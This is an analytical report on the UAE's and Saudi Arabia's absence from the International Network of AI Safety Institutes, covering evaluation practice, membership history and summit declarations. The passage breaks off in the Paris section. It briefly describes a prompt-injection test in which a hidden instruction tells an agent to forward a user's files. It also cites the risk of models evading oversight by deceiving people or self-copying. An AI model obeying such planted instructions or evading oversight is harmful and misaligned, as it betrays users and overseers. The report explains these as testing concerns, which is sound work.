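# The UAE and Saudi Arabia outside the International Network of AI Safety Institutes

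## Background: the network and the two Gulf states

The International Network of AI Safety Institutes is a group of government bodies that test advanced artificial intelligence (AI) and compare their testing methods. Nine countries and the European Union launched it in November 2024. The United Arab Emirates (UAE) and Saudi Arabia were not among them, and neither has joined since, although both governments finance some of the world's largest AI projects.

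The two states' absence from the network seems odd. A state that builds AI models, hosts the computers they run on and uses them in its ministries has strong reason to want good tests of them, and the network is the main place where governments discuss how to test. Whether the two states lose anything by staying outside depends on what the network does and what they already have at home.

### What an AI safety institute does

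An AI safety institute is a technical body, inside government or working under a government mandate, that studies and tests advanced AI. The UK set up the first after the AI safety summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023, and the US, Japan, Canada, France, South Korea and Singapore followed. Several now go by other names, including the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI).

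AISI describes its mission as giving governments "an empirical understanding of advanced AI". It has hired senior people from OpenAI and Google DeepMind, and it says it has priority access to the leading models. That access matters because testers need the developer's permission to examine a model before its release, and the two sides settle the terms between themselves.

The main tool of such a body is the evaluation, a structured test of what an AI system can do, or how it behaves, under stated conditions. For example, a government may want to know whether a new model could break into a computer without an expert's help. The testers set up an isolated machine with a known security flaw and a file containing a secret string of characters, then tell the model to find the string. Scoring is easy because the model either returns the right string or doesn't. Because a model's output varies between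 attempts, the testers repeat the exercise, say twenty times, and record the share of successes.

A model's test results depend on the conditions of the test. A model might succeed at a hacking task three times out of twenty when it gets a bare instruction and may take ten steps, but twelve times out of twenty when testers reword the instruction, let it write and run its own code, and allow it a hundred steps. Both figures are accurate, but a minister who hears only the first will underestimate what a patient criminal could do with the model. Evaluators use the term "elicitation" for the work of bringing out a model's full ability, and two competent teams that do it differently will report different numbers for the same model.

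The network exists to reduce this sort of problem. AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) sets out the steps on which the members have agreed guidance. An evaluator first defines the objective and picks a suitable benchmark, which is a fixed set of test tasks. The evaluator then chooses the settings under which the model produces its answers and the criteria for scoring them, both of which must match for two results to be comparable. Testers carry out elicitation in rounds, adjusting their approach until the result reflects what they set out to measure. They also keep logs so that they can tell whether the model failed or the test broke.

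### The network and its members

The network's ten members are Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the UK and the US. The network grew out of a statement that governments signed in Seoul in May 2024. Membership is not determined by the size of a country's AI industry, since Kenya is a member and China is not.

The network is a technical forum and has no regulatory role. *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*, a UK government press release of December 2025, states that its purpose is to build shared scientific understanding and "internationally recognised approaches" for measuring what advanced AI can do. Until then, the network had exchanged knowledge so that countries could align their practices. The press release describes no power to license a model, fine a developer or delay a release. Members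 that regulate AI, such as the European Union, do so under their own laws.

The same press release announced that the network had been renamed the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The members adopted the name at a meeting in San Diego in the first week of December 2025, held alongside the AI research conference NeurIPS. The UK became Network Coordinator. The UK government said the change reflected the group's long-term priorities and the pace of AI development. The new name omits the word "safety", which had also been dropped from the names of the British and American institutes earlier that year.

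The network's membership did not change after it was renamed, though the new name might have been more inviting than the old one to governments whose main interest in AI is growth. AISI listed the same ten members when the network met in Seoul in July 2026. In its official policy on international AI questions, the UAE government says it is ready to collaborate on "the exchange of expertise and best practices" and on AI standards, which is close to what the renamed network does.

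### The Emirati and Saudi programmes

Most of the UAE's AI effort is based in Abu Dhabi, which holds most of the country's sovereign wealth. The emirate's best-known AI company is G42, which builds and runs data centres and whose partners include Microsoft. G42 is closely tied to the state, as its chairman, Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed Al Nahyan, is also the UAE's national security adviser.

The Technology Innovation Institute (TII) is the applied research arm of Abu Dhabi's Advanced Technology Research Council and makes the Falcon family of language models. It added three models to the family in October 2026, including an Emirati Falcon, according to Al Bayan's *معهد الابتكار التكنولوجي يطلق "فالكون إماراتي" ونماذج ذكاء اصطناعي عربية* (2026).

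Abu Dhabi also has an AI university, the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence (MBZUAI), which builds models and trains researchers. Its K2 Horizon series of September 2026 comes in six versions, one of them small enough to run on a watch, as Combs (2026) reported in *UAE's AI university introduces world's largest 'fully open' models*. The university's model-building institute released the training data, code and intermediate checkpoints (copies of a model saved during training) along with the finished models, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *Abu Dhabi AI Institute Releases Fully Open-Source Models With Training Data, Code* (2026). Any outside tester, from a student to a government institute in London or Singapore, can therefore examine K2 Horizon without permission.

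The fourth Emirati body is the Cybersecurity Council, which is responsible for national cybersecurity strategy and rules. It also covers AI and cloud computing, and it is the closest the UAE has to a government tester of AI.

Saudi Arabia concentrates responsibility for AI in fewer bodies than the UAE does. According to People Matters, the Saudi Data and Artificial Intelligence Authority (SDAIA), established in 2019, leads the national AI strategy under its chairman, Crown Prince Mohammed bin Salman. The law firm Gowling WLG describes SDAIA as the country's main authority for all data and AI matters, responsible for development as well as regulation and oversight.

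The commercial counterpart is Humain, a company that the crown prince also chairs. The Public Investment Fund, the kingdom's sovereign wealth fund, launched it in May 2025. Humain works on data centres, cloud services and models. At a technology conference in Riyadh that opened on 31 August 2026, it presented M3, an Arabic model with weights that anyone can download. Al Majalla's *LEAP 2026* puts the model's training data at more than one trillion Arabic tokens, which are words or pieces of words.

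The biggest AI project in the two states is the campus that the UAE and the US announced for Abu Dhabi in May 2025, with a planned power capacity of five gigawatts. Its sponsors called it the largest such site outside the US. The Saudi government's Hexagon data centre in Riyadh has about a tenth of that capacity, at 480 megawatts. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Saudi Arabia Doubles Down on AI Ambitions* reports that Hexagon opened in early 2026, billed as the largest government-run data centre in the world. The article also reports that Saudi AI companies have raised $9.1 billion.

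These figures cover buildings, electricity and money, where the two states are strong. Neither state makes frontier models, meaning general-purpose models at or near the highest level of capability at the time. Much of the most capable AI that their ministries and companies use therefore probably comes from foreign developers. An Emirati or Saudi tester who wanted to examine such a model before its release would have to ask its developer for access.

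### Whether either state has a testing body of its own

As of early December 2026, neither government appears to have a body dedicated to testing advanced models as AISI does, though the UAE has come closer than Saudi Arabia.

In July 2025 the Mohammed Bin Rashid School of Government in Dubai published a brief, *A Strategic AI Safety Imperative*. It argued that the UAE should found an AI safety institute to work on security research, ways of verifying what AI systems do, and international coordination. The argument was partly commercial, since the UAE had just accepted security obligations in return for American chips and the school thought an institute would help the country meet them.

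No institute of that name followed, but the National AI Test and Validation Lab launched in May 2026. Open Innovation AI (2026), the Emirati software company that set it up with the Cybersecurity Council and the American network-equipment maker Cisco, says the lab tests AI models, agents (systems that carry out tasks on their own) and applications. The Council governs the lab, and systems that pass receive a national certification mark. The partners said at the launch that the lab was already operating and that its customers would include government bodies, banks, hospitals, energy companies, and Emirati developers who want to show that a model meets national requirements before they sell it. Digital Watch's *UAE launches national AI security lab for certification and cyber resilience*, written outside the partnership, also describes the lab as a place to assess systems before deployment.

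The UAE has a government body that tests AI, but whether it is an AI safety institute depends on what it tests for. Much of the list that Open Innovation AI gives concerns attacks on an AI system: leaks of private data, tampering with a model's files, jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to ignore its restrictions) and prompt injection. To check for prompt injection, a tester might ask an AI agent to summarise a document containing a hidden instruction to forward the user's files to a stranger, and see whether the agent obeys. The hacking evaluation described earlier instead measures what a model could do for a user who means harm. A model might resist every hidden instruction and still be very good at helping such a user hack.

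The line is not sharp, because the lab also promises to test models for "robustness and safety" and to examine the risks that arise when agents use tools. But its announcement does not mention tests for help with biological or chemical weapons, or access to foreign developers' unreleased models. The planned volume also suggests automated checks rather than elicitation, in which people work on one model for days or weeks. The partners aim to analyse tens of thousands of agents a year, and even twenty thousand would be about 55 a day, too many for elicitation of that kind.

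There is also very little evidence by which to judge the lab. Searches up to December 2026 found coverage of its launch but no published test results. Al Bayan's *إطلاق نموذج ذكاء اصطناعي متقدم للأمن السيبراني خلال «جيسيك»* (2026) reports that the Cybersecurity Council and Open Innovation AI jointly launched a cybersecurity model in September 2026. If the lab ever tests that model, the test will not be independent, because the two organisations will be evaluating their own product.

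The UAE government's policy lists the Cybersecurity Council and the country's membership in the Friends Group of the Hiroshima AI Process, an international initiative on AI governance, under safety, but it names no testing institute. ADIA Lab, a research centre in Abu Dhabi, has agreed with a Luxembourg institute to build a test environment for the risks that appear when many AI agents interact, according to Middle East AI News' *ADIA-LIST alliance tackles multi-agent AI risks*. This is evaluation research, but it is a partnership between two research centres on one class of problem.

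Saudi Arabia's relevant documents cover risk management and leave testing to others. SDAIA published a national AI risk management framework in April 2026 and launched it publicly in July, as Arab News reported in *Kingdom launches framework for responsible AI adoption* (2026). The framework applies to both government and private organisations. According to Gowling WLG, an organisation lists the risks of its AI system, rates the likelihood and impact of each from one to four, and multiplies the two ratings. A risk rated three for both scores nine, which counts as high. In the framework's worked example, a government office uses a language model to draft internal reports, and all eight risks identified are rated medium.

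This is a sensible practice for an office buying software, but it does not measure how capable the model is. Gowling WLG notes that the framework sets neither performance benchmarks nor rules for testing models. An organisation could complete the chart without having run an evaluation in the sense used here.

A second Saudi text, the draft Responsible Artificial Intelligence Policy, may go further because it includes a testing requirement. SDAIA held a consultation on the draft from 3 April to 3 May 2026. Digital Policy Alert, a database of digital regulation, lists the consultation as closed and under review, and there is no sign yet that SDAIA has adopted the policy. Even if SDAIA adopts it, requiring tests is not the same as having a public body with the staff and computers to do them.

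The other Saudi candidate is the International Center for Artificial Intelligence Research and Ethics in Riyadh, which works under the auspices of UNESCO. *The International Center for Artificial Intelligence Research and Ethics (ICARE)* (2025), an entry in the OECD's policy database, describes it as an independent centre for research and ethics. According to Okaz, when the Saudi cabinet approved the centre's statute, the head of SDAIA described its work as research support, public awareness of AI ethics, training, policy development and international cooperation, a list that does not include testing models.

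SDAIA helped prepare the International AI Safety Report 2026, a survey of research on advanced AI and its risks. It was SDAIA's second year contributing, according to Al Riyadh Daily's *Saudi Arabia Participates in Drafting the International AI Safety Report 2026*. But surveying other people's test results requires a different kind of staff from producing them. Searches in English and Arabic found no Saudi body dedicated to testing advanced models, though they could easily have missed a team working quietly inside SDAIA or a security agency.

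## How membership was set and what joining appears to require

Governments settled the network's membership over about four months in 2024 and have not changed it since. None appears to have published the reasons for the choice, so anyone who wants to know what joining requires has to infer it from a few official texts and from which countries were included or left out.

### From Seoul to San Francisco

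On 21 May 2024, at the AI summit in Seoul, ten countries and the European Union endorsed the *Seoul Statement of Intent toward International Cooperation on AI Safety Science* (UK Government, 2024). The countries were Australia, Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, Singapore, South Korea, the UK and the US.

The signatories praised efforts to create public institutions to research and test AI, and listed ways they might cooperate, such as sharing information about models or building evaluations together. They mentioned the network only in the last paragraph, where they expressed a "shared ambition to develop an international network among key partners". They did not define "key partners" or promise every signatory a seat.

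Gina Raimondo, then US Commerce Secretary, announced the network's launch at the same summit. According to *The AI Safety Institute International Network* (2024), a paper from the Center for Strategic and International Studies in Washington, Germany and Italy were potential members at that point because they had signed the summit statement.

Four months later, the U.S. Department of Commerce's *U.S. Secretary of Commerce Raimondo and U.S. Secretary of State Blinken Announce* (2024) named ten "initial members". The list included Kenya but no longer included Germany or Italy. NIST (2024), the standards agency that housed the US institute, published the same news on 18 September. Kenya had not signed the statement of 21 May, but a day after that statement its minister joined ministers from India, Saudi Arabia and many other countries in a broader one, reproduced in "The World and Japan" Database's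 *Seoul Ministerial Statement for Advancing AI Safety, Innovation and Inclusivity* (2024).

The two American departments gave no reason for the change. Adan, Guest and Araujo (2024) observed in *Key questions for the International Network of AI Safety Institutes*, a commentary for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), that Germany and Italy would take part only through the EU. This is a fair description of the outcome but can't fully explain it, because France is also in the EU and has its own seat.

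The announcement gives two hints about how the organisers thought about membership. They expected each member to send experts from its AI safety institute "or equivalent government-backed scientific office", so they were already allowing for members without an institute. Raimondo also described the effort as coordination with "our allies and like-minded partners", which is a political test rather than a scientific one.

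The members first met in San Francisco on 20 and 21 November 2024, with the US institute as the first chair. All ten had agreed on a mission statement beforehand but on little else about how the network would run, and they had become members before there were any rules for membership. In its fact sheet for the meeting, the U.S. Department of Commerce wrote that members would use the two days to discuss governance, structure and how often to meet.

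Attendance was wider than membership. Commerce invited AI developers, academics, civil society groups and "scientists from non-Network governments", without naming the governments. An Emirati or Saudi scientist may have attended, but we could infer little about membership from that, since attending a workshop means much less than being listed as a member.

Contributing money does not seem to have been a condition of membership either. The US Commerce Department announced more than $11 million for research on AI-generated content. The US, Australia and South Korea provided the government share, and charitable funders supplied the rest. Kenya and six other members made no pledge in that announcement and remained members.

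### Who counts as a member

The mission statement is the closest thing the network has to a charter. In it, the International Network of AI Safety Institutes (2024) describes its members as "AI safety institutes and government mandated offices that facilitate AI safety and evaluation". Read literally, this means the members are the institutes and offices, whose leaders "have therefore come together to collaborate as Network Members". However, everyone, including the governments concerned, lists the members as countries.

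A government that wants to take part needs an office to send, and a minister's signature would not be enough on this reading. But the members call themselves technical organisations and set no minimum for staff, budget or legal powers. The verb "facilitate" would cover an office that pays for or coordinates other people's tests and runs none itself.

The network's members include several kinds of institution. According to CSIS, Singapore's institute was the Digital Trust Centre, part of Nanyang Technological University, and South Korea's belonged to a government-funded electronics research institute. The American and Japanese institutes were part of agencies concerned with standards and technology. The EU's representative, the AI Office, is a regulator that helps enforce the AI Act, so regulatory power does not disqualify an office from membership.

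The members then set out four areas of work. In research, they plan to study the risks and capabilities of advanced AI and share the most relevant results. In testing, they plan to build common best practices, possibly through joint testing exercises. The guidance work covers shared approaches to tasks such as interpreting test results. The fourth area, inclusion, is the only one that concerns countries outside the network.

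Under inclusion, the members undertake to "actively engage countries, partners, and stakeholders in all regions of the world" by sharing information and technical tools, in the hope that more people can take part "in the science and practice of AI safety". They promise to help outsiders but do not offer to let them in, and they do not mention new participants. They also qualify the promise with "where appropriate", and use similar words in each of the other three areas, so a government in Abu Dhabi or Riyadh could not use it to demand anything in particular.

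### No published way to join

Searches up to December 2026 found no accession procedure, list of criteria or application form. Just before the San Francisco meeting, Adan and colleagues concluded that the network had no formal procedures for deciding who was eligible, or for making any other decision. They thought it was better understood as a gathering of separate bodies than as a single body. It had no secretariat, and the British and American institutes did most of the organising.

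The UK is now Network Coordinator, so countries that want to join have an obvious office to write to. But the UK government set out no membership rules when it announced that role, and the network's 2026 publications are about evaluation methods.

CSIS thought in 2024 that the network worked by consensus, or by letting members opt in to projects, because nobody had set up anything else. If that still holds, an applicant would probably need every existing member to agree, or at least none to object. This is an inference from how such groups usually behave, and no published case confirms it.

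The word "initial" in the American announcements led Adan and colleagues to suspect that the organisers wanted to add members. It was a reasonable guess, but the network has added none so far. The same ten names appear in the announcement of September 2024, in the press release of December 2025 and in AISI's account of the Seoul meeting of July 2026.

### Testing the possible conditions

Five conditions for joining seem plausible: signing the Seoul Statement of Intent, having a government office for AI safety, having technical capacity, being politically trusted by the members, and getting their consent. The countries that fit the pattern badly are the most useful for testing these conditions. The table shows the results and separates institutes from looser kinds of office.

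| Possible condition | Is it necessary? | Is it sufficient? |
|---|---|---|
| Signing the Seoul Statement in May 2024 | No: Kenya | No: Germany, Italy |
| An AI safety institute | No: Kenya, Australia | Probably not: India |
| Some government office that works on AI safety | Probably | No: Germany |
| Strong technical capacity | No: Kenya | No: China |
| Political trust | Probably | No: Germany, Italy |
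| Consent of the existing members | Probably | Untested |

The evidence is clearest on the Seoul signature, since Kenya joined without having signed, while Germany and Italy had signed and did not get in. However, the mission statement opens by "affirming and building on" the Seoul text, so Kenya endorsed that text when it joined, six months after the other members had. A newcomer might have to do the same, which would be a very small commitment.

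Countries did not need an institute to join at the start. Shortly before the San Francisco meeting, CSIS wrote that Kenya and Australia had yet to state clearly whether they would establish one. Australia has since decided to, but has moved slowly. In May 2026, eighteen months after Australia became a member, the Australian Government (2026) still described its institute as "currently being established" when it signed a cooperation agreement with the UK.

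India is the reverse case. Its government announced an AI safety institute in 2025, and the country hosted the AI Impact Summit in February 2026. The network planned to meet there, according to the UK AI Security Institute's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*. Yet India was not on the membership list then or in July. I put less weight on this case than on Kenya's, because the announced institute may not yet be doing much and there is no record of whether India asked to join.

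Germany's case shows that having a suitable office is not enough either. Its long-standing federal cybersecurity agency, the BSI, had staff who could have filled a seat in 2024. Germany also has a public research body, the Institute for AI Safety and Security at the German Aerospace Center (DLR). DLR's *Overcoming borders for safe AI* (2025) reports that the institute was working on joint projects with Japan's AI safety institute in October 2025, when Germany was still outside the network. Whether a country needs an office at all is harder to settle. Every member is presumably represented by one, so there is no counterexample, and the mission statement also suggests that an office is needed.

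*Germany Establishes an AI Safety and Security Institute* (Pralle, Frei and colleagues, 2026) reports that Germany's National Security Council decided on 8 June 2026 to found an institute, more than two years after Germany had signed in Seoul. The government started with what it calls a virtual institution, which draws on people already at the BSI and the Federal Network Agency. A ministry spokesperson reportedly confirmed in early August that this core was operating, and the institute was formally announced on 31 August, with its seat in Berlin.

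According to Pralle and colleagues, joint statements with the UK and France indicate that the German institute is meant to become part of the growing international network of such institutes. That could mean the International Network itself or only the looser community of institutes that work together. In the UK statement, reproduced by the German-British Chamber of Industry & Commerce, the two countries commit to sharing best practice on AI evaluation and welcome a "growing international community" of public institutions, but they do not promise membership. AISI's July 2026 list predates the formal announcement, and searches found no later list that includes Germany. Italy signed in Seoul but is still not a member in its own right.

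Technical capacity does not explain membership any better. CSIS expected Kenya to contribute in specialised ways while the American, British and Singaporean institutes did more of the work, which suggests that Kenya did not have to match their capacity to join. China had far more capacity than Kenya but was not a member. Adan and colleagues pointed to the Shanghai AI Lab, which built a widely used evaluation platform and a safety benchmark covering biological, chemical and cyber weapons, and to a think tank inside the Chinese industry ministry that runs its own evaluations. TIME reported that on the day the San Francisco meeting opened, the Chinese company DeepSeek announced a model thought to be the first to rival OpenAI's o1.

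China's absence probably had more to do with politics than with its lack of an official national institute in 2024, since Kenya had no institute either and was a member. TIME called the absence "notable" and reported that Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, had recorded a message for the delegates about not letting the Chinese Communist Party write the rules. Adan and colleagues also expected the US and its allies to be reluctant to include China.

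China has since backed a different organisation, the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization, based in Shanghai. Representatives of 29 countries signed its founding agreement on 16 July 2026, according to Xinhua's *Ethiopia commits to enhanced global AI cooperation with WAICO membership* (2026). Ethiopia became a founding member when its minister signed. A government can see from that agreement what it is joining, but the network offers no comparable document.

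Political trust may therefore well be necessary for joining, though the evidence comes mostly from one country and a phrase of Raimondo's. It is clearly not sufficient, since the US left Germany and Italy, both close allies, off the list it announced. Perhaps the organisers wanted a small group, thought two seats were enough for the EU, and wanted an African member. Kenya is the only African member, and its inclusion fits the network's promise to engage every region. No published document confirms this explanation.

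Joining almost certainly requires the consent of existing members, since a voluntary group can hardly admit a country against their wishes. But the network has not admitted anyone since the United States announced the first ten members, so it is unclear how consent works or whether one reluctant member could block a newcomer.

### What CSIS and IAPS advised on enlargement

Both think tanks favoured a larger network, and both worried about what size would do to it.

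CSIS argued that the network should be open to more countries, because the risks of AI cross borders and because developing countries might notice dangers that existing members had missed. It weighed this against the drawbacks of working with governments that lack expertise, even friendly ones. It suggested requiring prospective members to show a minimum of expertise and capacity before joining. Countries that fell short could work with the network through partnerships with bodies such as the OECD or the G20.

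The proposal is sensible, but it would have been awkward to apply in 2024 because Kenya might well have failed the test. A test that applies only to countries joining later would also be hard to defend to a country such as India.

Adan and colleagues preferred three levels of membership. Core members would be countries with an established institute or an equivalent national body. They would vote, lead working groups and have access to all shared resources, but would need strong cybersecurity. Associate members would be countries whose government work on AI safety is at an early stage. They would join working groups and see selected resources but would not vote. Observers could be other countries, companies or universities, and would contribute to particular projects.

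Adan and colleagues thought the associate level might also suit a country with serious AI safety work that core members were reluctant to trust fully, whether because of weak cybersecurity or for geopolitical reasons. They were thinking mainly of China. An institute has reason to care about who else is in the group, because some techniques for eliciting a model's full ability could also help a rival build a more capable system.

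They also doubted that every country should found an institute just to join the network, which they thought might waste resources, and mentioned regional institutes as an alternative. The six states of the Gulf Cooperation Council, which include the UAE and Saudi Arabia, could in principle set up one institute to represent them all, but there is no sign that they plan to.

The network seems to have adopted none of this. Its published lists show a single class of member, with no associates or observers. This is unfortunate for the Gulf states, which would fit most easily at a middle level.

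### How the UAE and Saudi Arabia measure up

Neither state signed the Seoul Statement of Intent. Kenya's case shows that this need not matter.

The UAE's Cybersecurity Council, which governs the national test lab, could plausibly represent the country in the network. It fits the mission statement's description of a member fairly well, although the lab mostly tests resistance to attacks. Zawya's *UAE to set up new data, artificial intelligence authority* reports that the government also plans a data and AI authority, but the government has presented it as a way to become more efficient, which gives little reason to expect that the authority will do testing.

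Saudi Arabia would most likely send SDAIA, which has a clear government mandate but no known team that tests models. SDAIA would qualify today under a generous reading of "facilitate", but would have to build such a team first under a strict one.

Either government could easily afford an AI safety institute. CSIS found in 2024 that the members' institutes typically had budgets of around $10 million a year, and that the more established ones employed 20 to 30 people. The British institute was the exception at about £50 million. Building a team could also be quick. The core of Germany's institute was reportedly working within about two months of the decision, because the government borrowed staff from existing agencies. Singapore's example suggests that a centre at a university such as MBZUAI could serve as the institute if the government gave it the mandate.

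Independence would be harder to arrange. Pralle and colleagues warn that developers may withhold confidential material from a German institute that is too close to regulators with enforcement powers. SDAIA has a similar problem because it is a regulator and shares a chairman with Humain, whose models it might have to test. This could make a foreign developer hesitate to hand over an unreleased model, but it would not keep SDAIA out of the network, which already includes the EU's regulator.

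The network has no member from the Middle East and none where Arabic is an official language, gaps that the UAE and Saudi Arabia would fill. Members agree that evaluations should cover different languages and cultures, because a model's safeguards may work differently from one place to another. A tester who knows Gulf Arabic could, for example, check whether a model that refuses a dangerous request in English also refuses it in that dialect. In 2024, Adan and colleagues named the UAE, but not Saudi Arabia, as a country with near-frontier AI development whose absence weakened the network.

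The UAE's position on political trust has improved a good deal. *US decision to raise UAE export status will strengthen AI security* (Combs, 2026) reports that the US decided in July 2026 to raise the country's export status, which affects its access to sensitive American technology. In November the UAE joined a declaration on protecting such technology from unauthorised transfer and misuse. *UAE signs San Francisco Declaration for safeguarding sensitive AI technology* (Combs, 2026) lists ten signatories, six of which belong to the network: Australia, Japan, Singapore, South Korea, the UK and the US. Qatar also signed. Saudi Arabia is not on the list, which may only mean it had not signed yet.

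If anything is keeping the UAE out of the network in late 2026, American suspicion is a weaker explanation than it would have been in 2024. It would be odd for the US to let the UAE buy its most sensitive hardware and then object to Emirati officials discussing how to score a benchmark. However, the US could trust the UAE with chips but not with test methods.

### Whether either state applied

Brief searches in December 2026 found no record of an application by either state, an invitation to either, or a refusal. This is weak evidence that none occurred, because governments often gauge each other's interest in private, and a refusal made that way would leave no public record.

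The UAE government's published policy does not mention joining the network as a goal, and the government backed a certification lab although the Mohammed Bin Rashid School of Government had urged it to create an AI safety institute. This indirect evidence suggests that the government more likely has other priorities than wants to join and can't. There is even less evidence about Saudi Arabia.

The absence of the UAE and Saudi Arabia may not need a special explanation. No country has joined since September 2024, not even Germany, which signed the founding text and has far closer ties to most of the members than either Gulf state does. Outsiders cannot tell whether the network turned the two states away or simply stopped growing. Germany's new institute may help to show which. If the members admit it, other governments will have their first example of how a country joins, which Emirati or Saudi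 officials could cite.

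## What the two governments signed at the AI summits

The UAE and Saudi Arabia stayed outside the network, but both governments have endorsed declarations about AI safety at the AI summits. These international meetings began at Bletchley Park in England in November 2023 and continued in Seoul, Paris and New Delhi. The UAE endorsed a text at all four, and Saudi Arabia at all except Paris. In one of these texts, both governments said they planned to share data for testing AI models, which is close to what the network's members do.

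### What an endorsement commits a government to

Summit declarations state what governments believe and intend but have no legal force, so a government that endorses a call for better testing tools is not legally required to build any. None of the texts from the four summits sets a budget for testing, provides for inspections or specifies a penalty.

The verbs in a summit statement show how much a government is offering. Ministers who "resolve" or "plan" to do something announce an intention that others can later quote back to them. "Recognising" something means accepting that it matters, while "taking note" of it means acknowledging little more than its existence.

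A government can also attend a summit without endorsing its text. The UK Government listed New Zealand as confirmed for Bletchley, but New Zealand didn't join the Bletchley Declaration until October 2024, almost a year after the meeting.

Neither endorsing a declaration nor belonging to a technical body is legally binding, but a minister can endorse a declaration in an afternoon without hiring anyone, while membership takes staff and continuing work. If a member of the network drops out of a joint testing exercise, the others will notice that its results are missing.

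| Summit and text | UAE | Saudi Arabia | Testing and safety institutes in the text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley, November 2023: Bletchley Declaration | Yes | Yes | Testing tools and public sector capability; no institutes |
| Seoul, 21 May 2024: leaders' Seoul Declaration, with the Statement of Intent | No | No | Support for institutes and for networks between them |
| Seoul, 22 May 2024: Ministerial Statement | Yes | Yes | A plan to share evaluation datasets through institutes or similar bodies |
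| Paris, February 2025: statement on inclusive and sustainable AI | Yes | No | Nothing on either |
| New Delhi, February 2026: New Delhi Declaration | Yes | Yes | A voluntary collection of tools and benchmarks; no institutes |

### Bletchley Park, November 2023

The UAE's minister of state for AI, Omar Sultan Al Olama, attended the first summit (The National, 2023). Abdullah Al-Ghamdi, the president of SDAIA, represented Saudi Arabia and met the British minister for AI, Viscount Camrose (Arab News, *Saudi Arabia is one of 28 countries to sign Bletchley Declaration*, 2023). Abu Dhabi's Technology Innovation Institute took part separately, and the UK Government listed it alongside universities and non-profit groups.

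The UK Government's *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023) lists 28 countries and the EU, including the UAE, Saudi Arabia and China. The governments agreed that the most capable models could cause serious harm and that their developers have a particularly strong responsibility to test them. They also set themselves an agenda that included evaluation metrics, tools for safety testing and more public sector capability.

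The declaration does not mention AI safety institutes. An institute is an obvious way to build public sector capability, but there are other ways. The Emirati test lab that opened in 2026 would probably count as one. Saudi Arabia has no known equivalent, so its government has done less than the UAE's to act on this part of the declaration it endorsed.

In the declaration, the governments resolved to support "an internationally inclusive network of scientific research on frontier AI safety", a year before the International Network first met. That commitment is looser than the promise of membership it could be mistaken for, because the same sentence covers existing and new collaboration of every kind, including "plurilateral" collaboration, which means cooperation among a limited group of countries. An Emirati official could cite the word "inclusive" to argue that the network should admit more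 countries, and a British official could reply that "plurilateral" allows a group of ten.

### Seoul, May 2024

South Korea and the UK hosted the second summit on 21 and 22 May 2024. It produced three government texts, which did not all have the same signatories. The Australian Government's *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024) reproduces all three. AI companies, including some from the Middle East, also made pledges at the summit, but these did not commit any government.

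On the first day of the Seoul summit, the leaders of ten countries and the EU agreed to the Seoul Declaration. The network grew out of the declaration's annex, the Seoul Statement of Intent. Neither the UAE nor Saudi Arabia was among the ten countries.

In the declaration, the leaders supported each other's efforts to create or expand AI safety institutes, and said they would promote cooperation by "nurturing networks between these organizations". They limited this support to the efforts of "the participants to this Declaration", which would have excluded an institute in Abu Dhabi or Riyadh. The leaders also promised to include a wide range of others in conversations about AI governance, a much weaker offer.

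Ministers met on the second day, and this time both Gulf states took part. The Seoul Ministerial Statement lists 27 countries and the EU, including all ten countries from the leaders' group. China, Brazil and Ireland, which had endorsed the Bletchley text, are not listed.

The ministers described testing in more detail than governments did in any other text open to the two states. They named two severe risks that evaluators might look for. A model could give meaningful help to someone trying to make chemical or biological weapons, or it could evade human oversight, for example by deceiving people or copying itself without permission. The ministers also accepted a growing role in promoting outside evaluations of frontier models that companies develop in their own countries. This role requires little of the UAE or Saudi Arabia for now, since neither makes frontier models.

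In the passage closest to the network's work, the ministers planned to work through AI safety institutes and "other relevant institutions" to share best practices and evaluation datasets "as appropriate", and to collaborate on guidelines for safety testing. They also wanted test methods to account for different cultures and languages.

So since May 2024 both governments have had a text they can cite when asking a network member for test materials. An official at SDAIA could write to AISI, quote the passage and ask for the questions AISI uses to check whether a model's safeguards work in different languages. AISI could still refuse, because "as appropriate" leaves the decision to the sender, and some test questions are dangerous to circulate. But the ministers did not make sharing conditional on membership of the network, which did not yet exist, or on having an AI safety institute, since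 "other relevant institutions" could cover SDAIA or the UAE's Cybersecurity Council.

The leaders' group mattered far more for membership in the network than the ministers' statement did. Nine of the group's eleven signatories became members, and the EU represented the other two, Germany and Italy. Of the seventeen countries that endorsed only the ministers' statement, only Kenya joined. Excluding Spain and the Netherlands, which the EU also represents, that is one country in fifteen.

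Like the two Gulf states, Kenya had endorsed the Bletchley Declaration and the Ministerial Statement but had no part in the leaders' texts. It still joined the network, so being outside the leaders' group did not rule out membership, though it made it much less likely.

It is harder to explain why the two states were outside the leaders' group. The group consisted of the G7, a long-standing club of rich democracies, plus the EU, Australia, Singapore and South Korea. Its members seem to have started from an existing club and added a few partners, so they probably did not consider and reject the UAE and Saudi Arabia individually. The leaders also referred to a leaders' session on safety testing at Bletchley, which suggests that a smaller group had already formed by then.

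The leaders' declaration also calls to "protect and promote democratic values". Neither the Bletchley Declaration nor the Ministerial Statement contains that phrase, though both refer to human rights. The UAE and Saudi Arabia are monarchies whose rulers do not stand for election, and they might have found the leaders' wording awkward to endorse. The phrase's absence from the other texts is only weak evidence of this, since drafters of a text for 27 countries have reason to leave out whatever some of them would dislike. But the leaders' wording is consistent with Gina Raimondo's later description of the network's members as "allies and like-minded partners".

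### Paris, February 2025

France and India chaired the third summit, on 10 and 11 February 2025. It was much larger than the first two, with participants from more than 100 countries. The closing statement published by the Prime Minister of Canada (2025) lists 58 countries, the EU and the African Union Commission as signatories. The signatories include the UAE but not Saudi Arabia.

The French presidency's version, *Déclaration sur une intelligence artificielle durable et inclusive* (2025), lists the same names. Deccan Herald reported that the presidency thought more countries might sign in the hours after the event, so Saudi Arabia could have signed late, though neither list includes it.

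The Saudi government does not seem to have explained its absence. The statement's references to human rights are probably not the reason, because Saudi ministers had accepted similar language in Seoul nine months earlier. The UAE had a clear commercial interest in good relations with the French hosts. President Emmanuel Macron was expecting between €30 billion and €50 billion of Emirati finance for a data centre campus in France.

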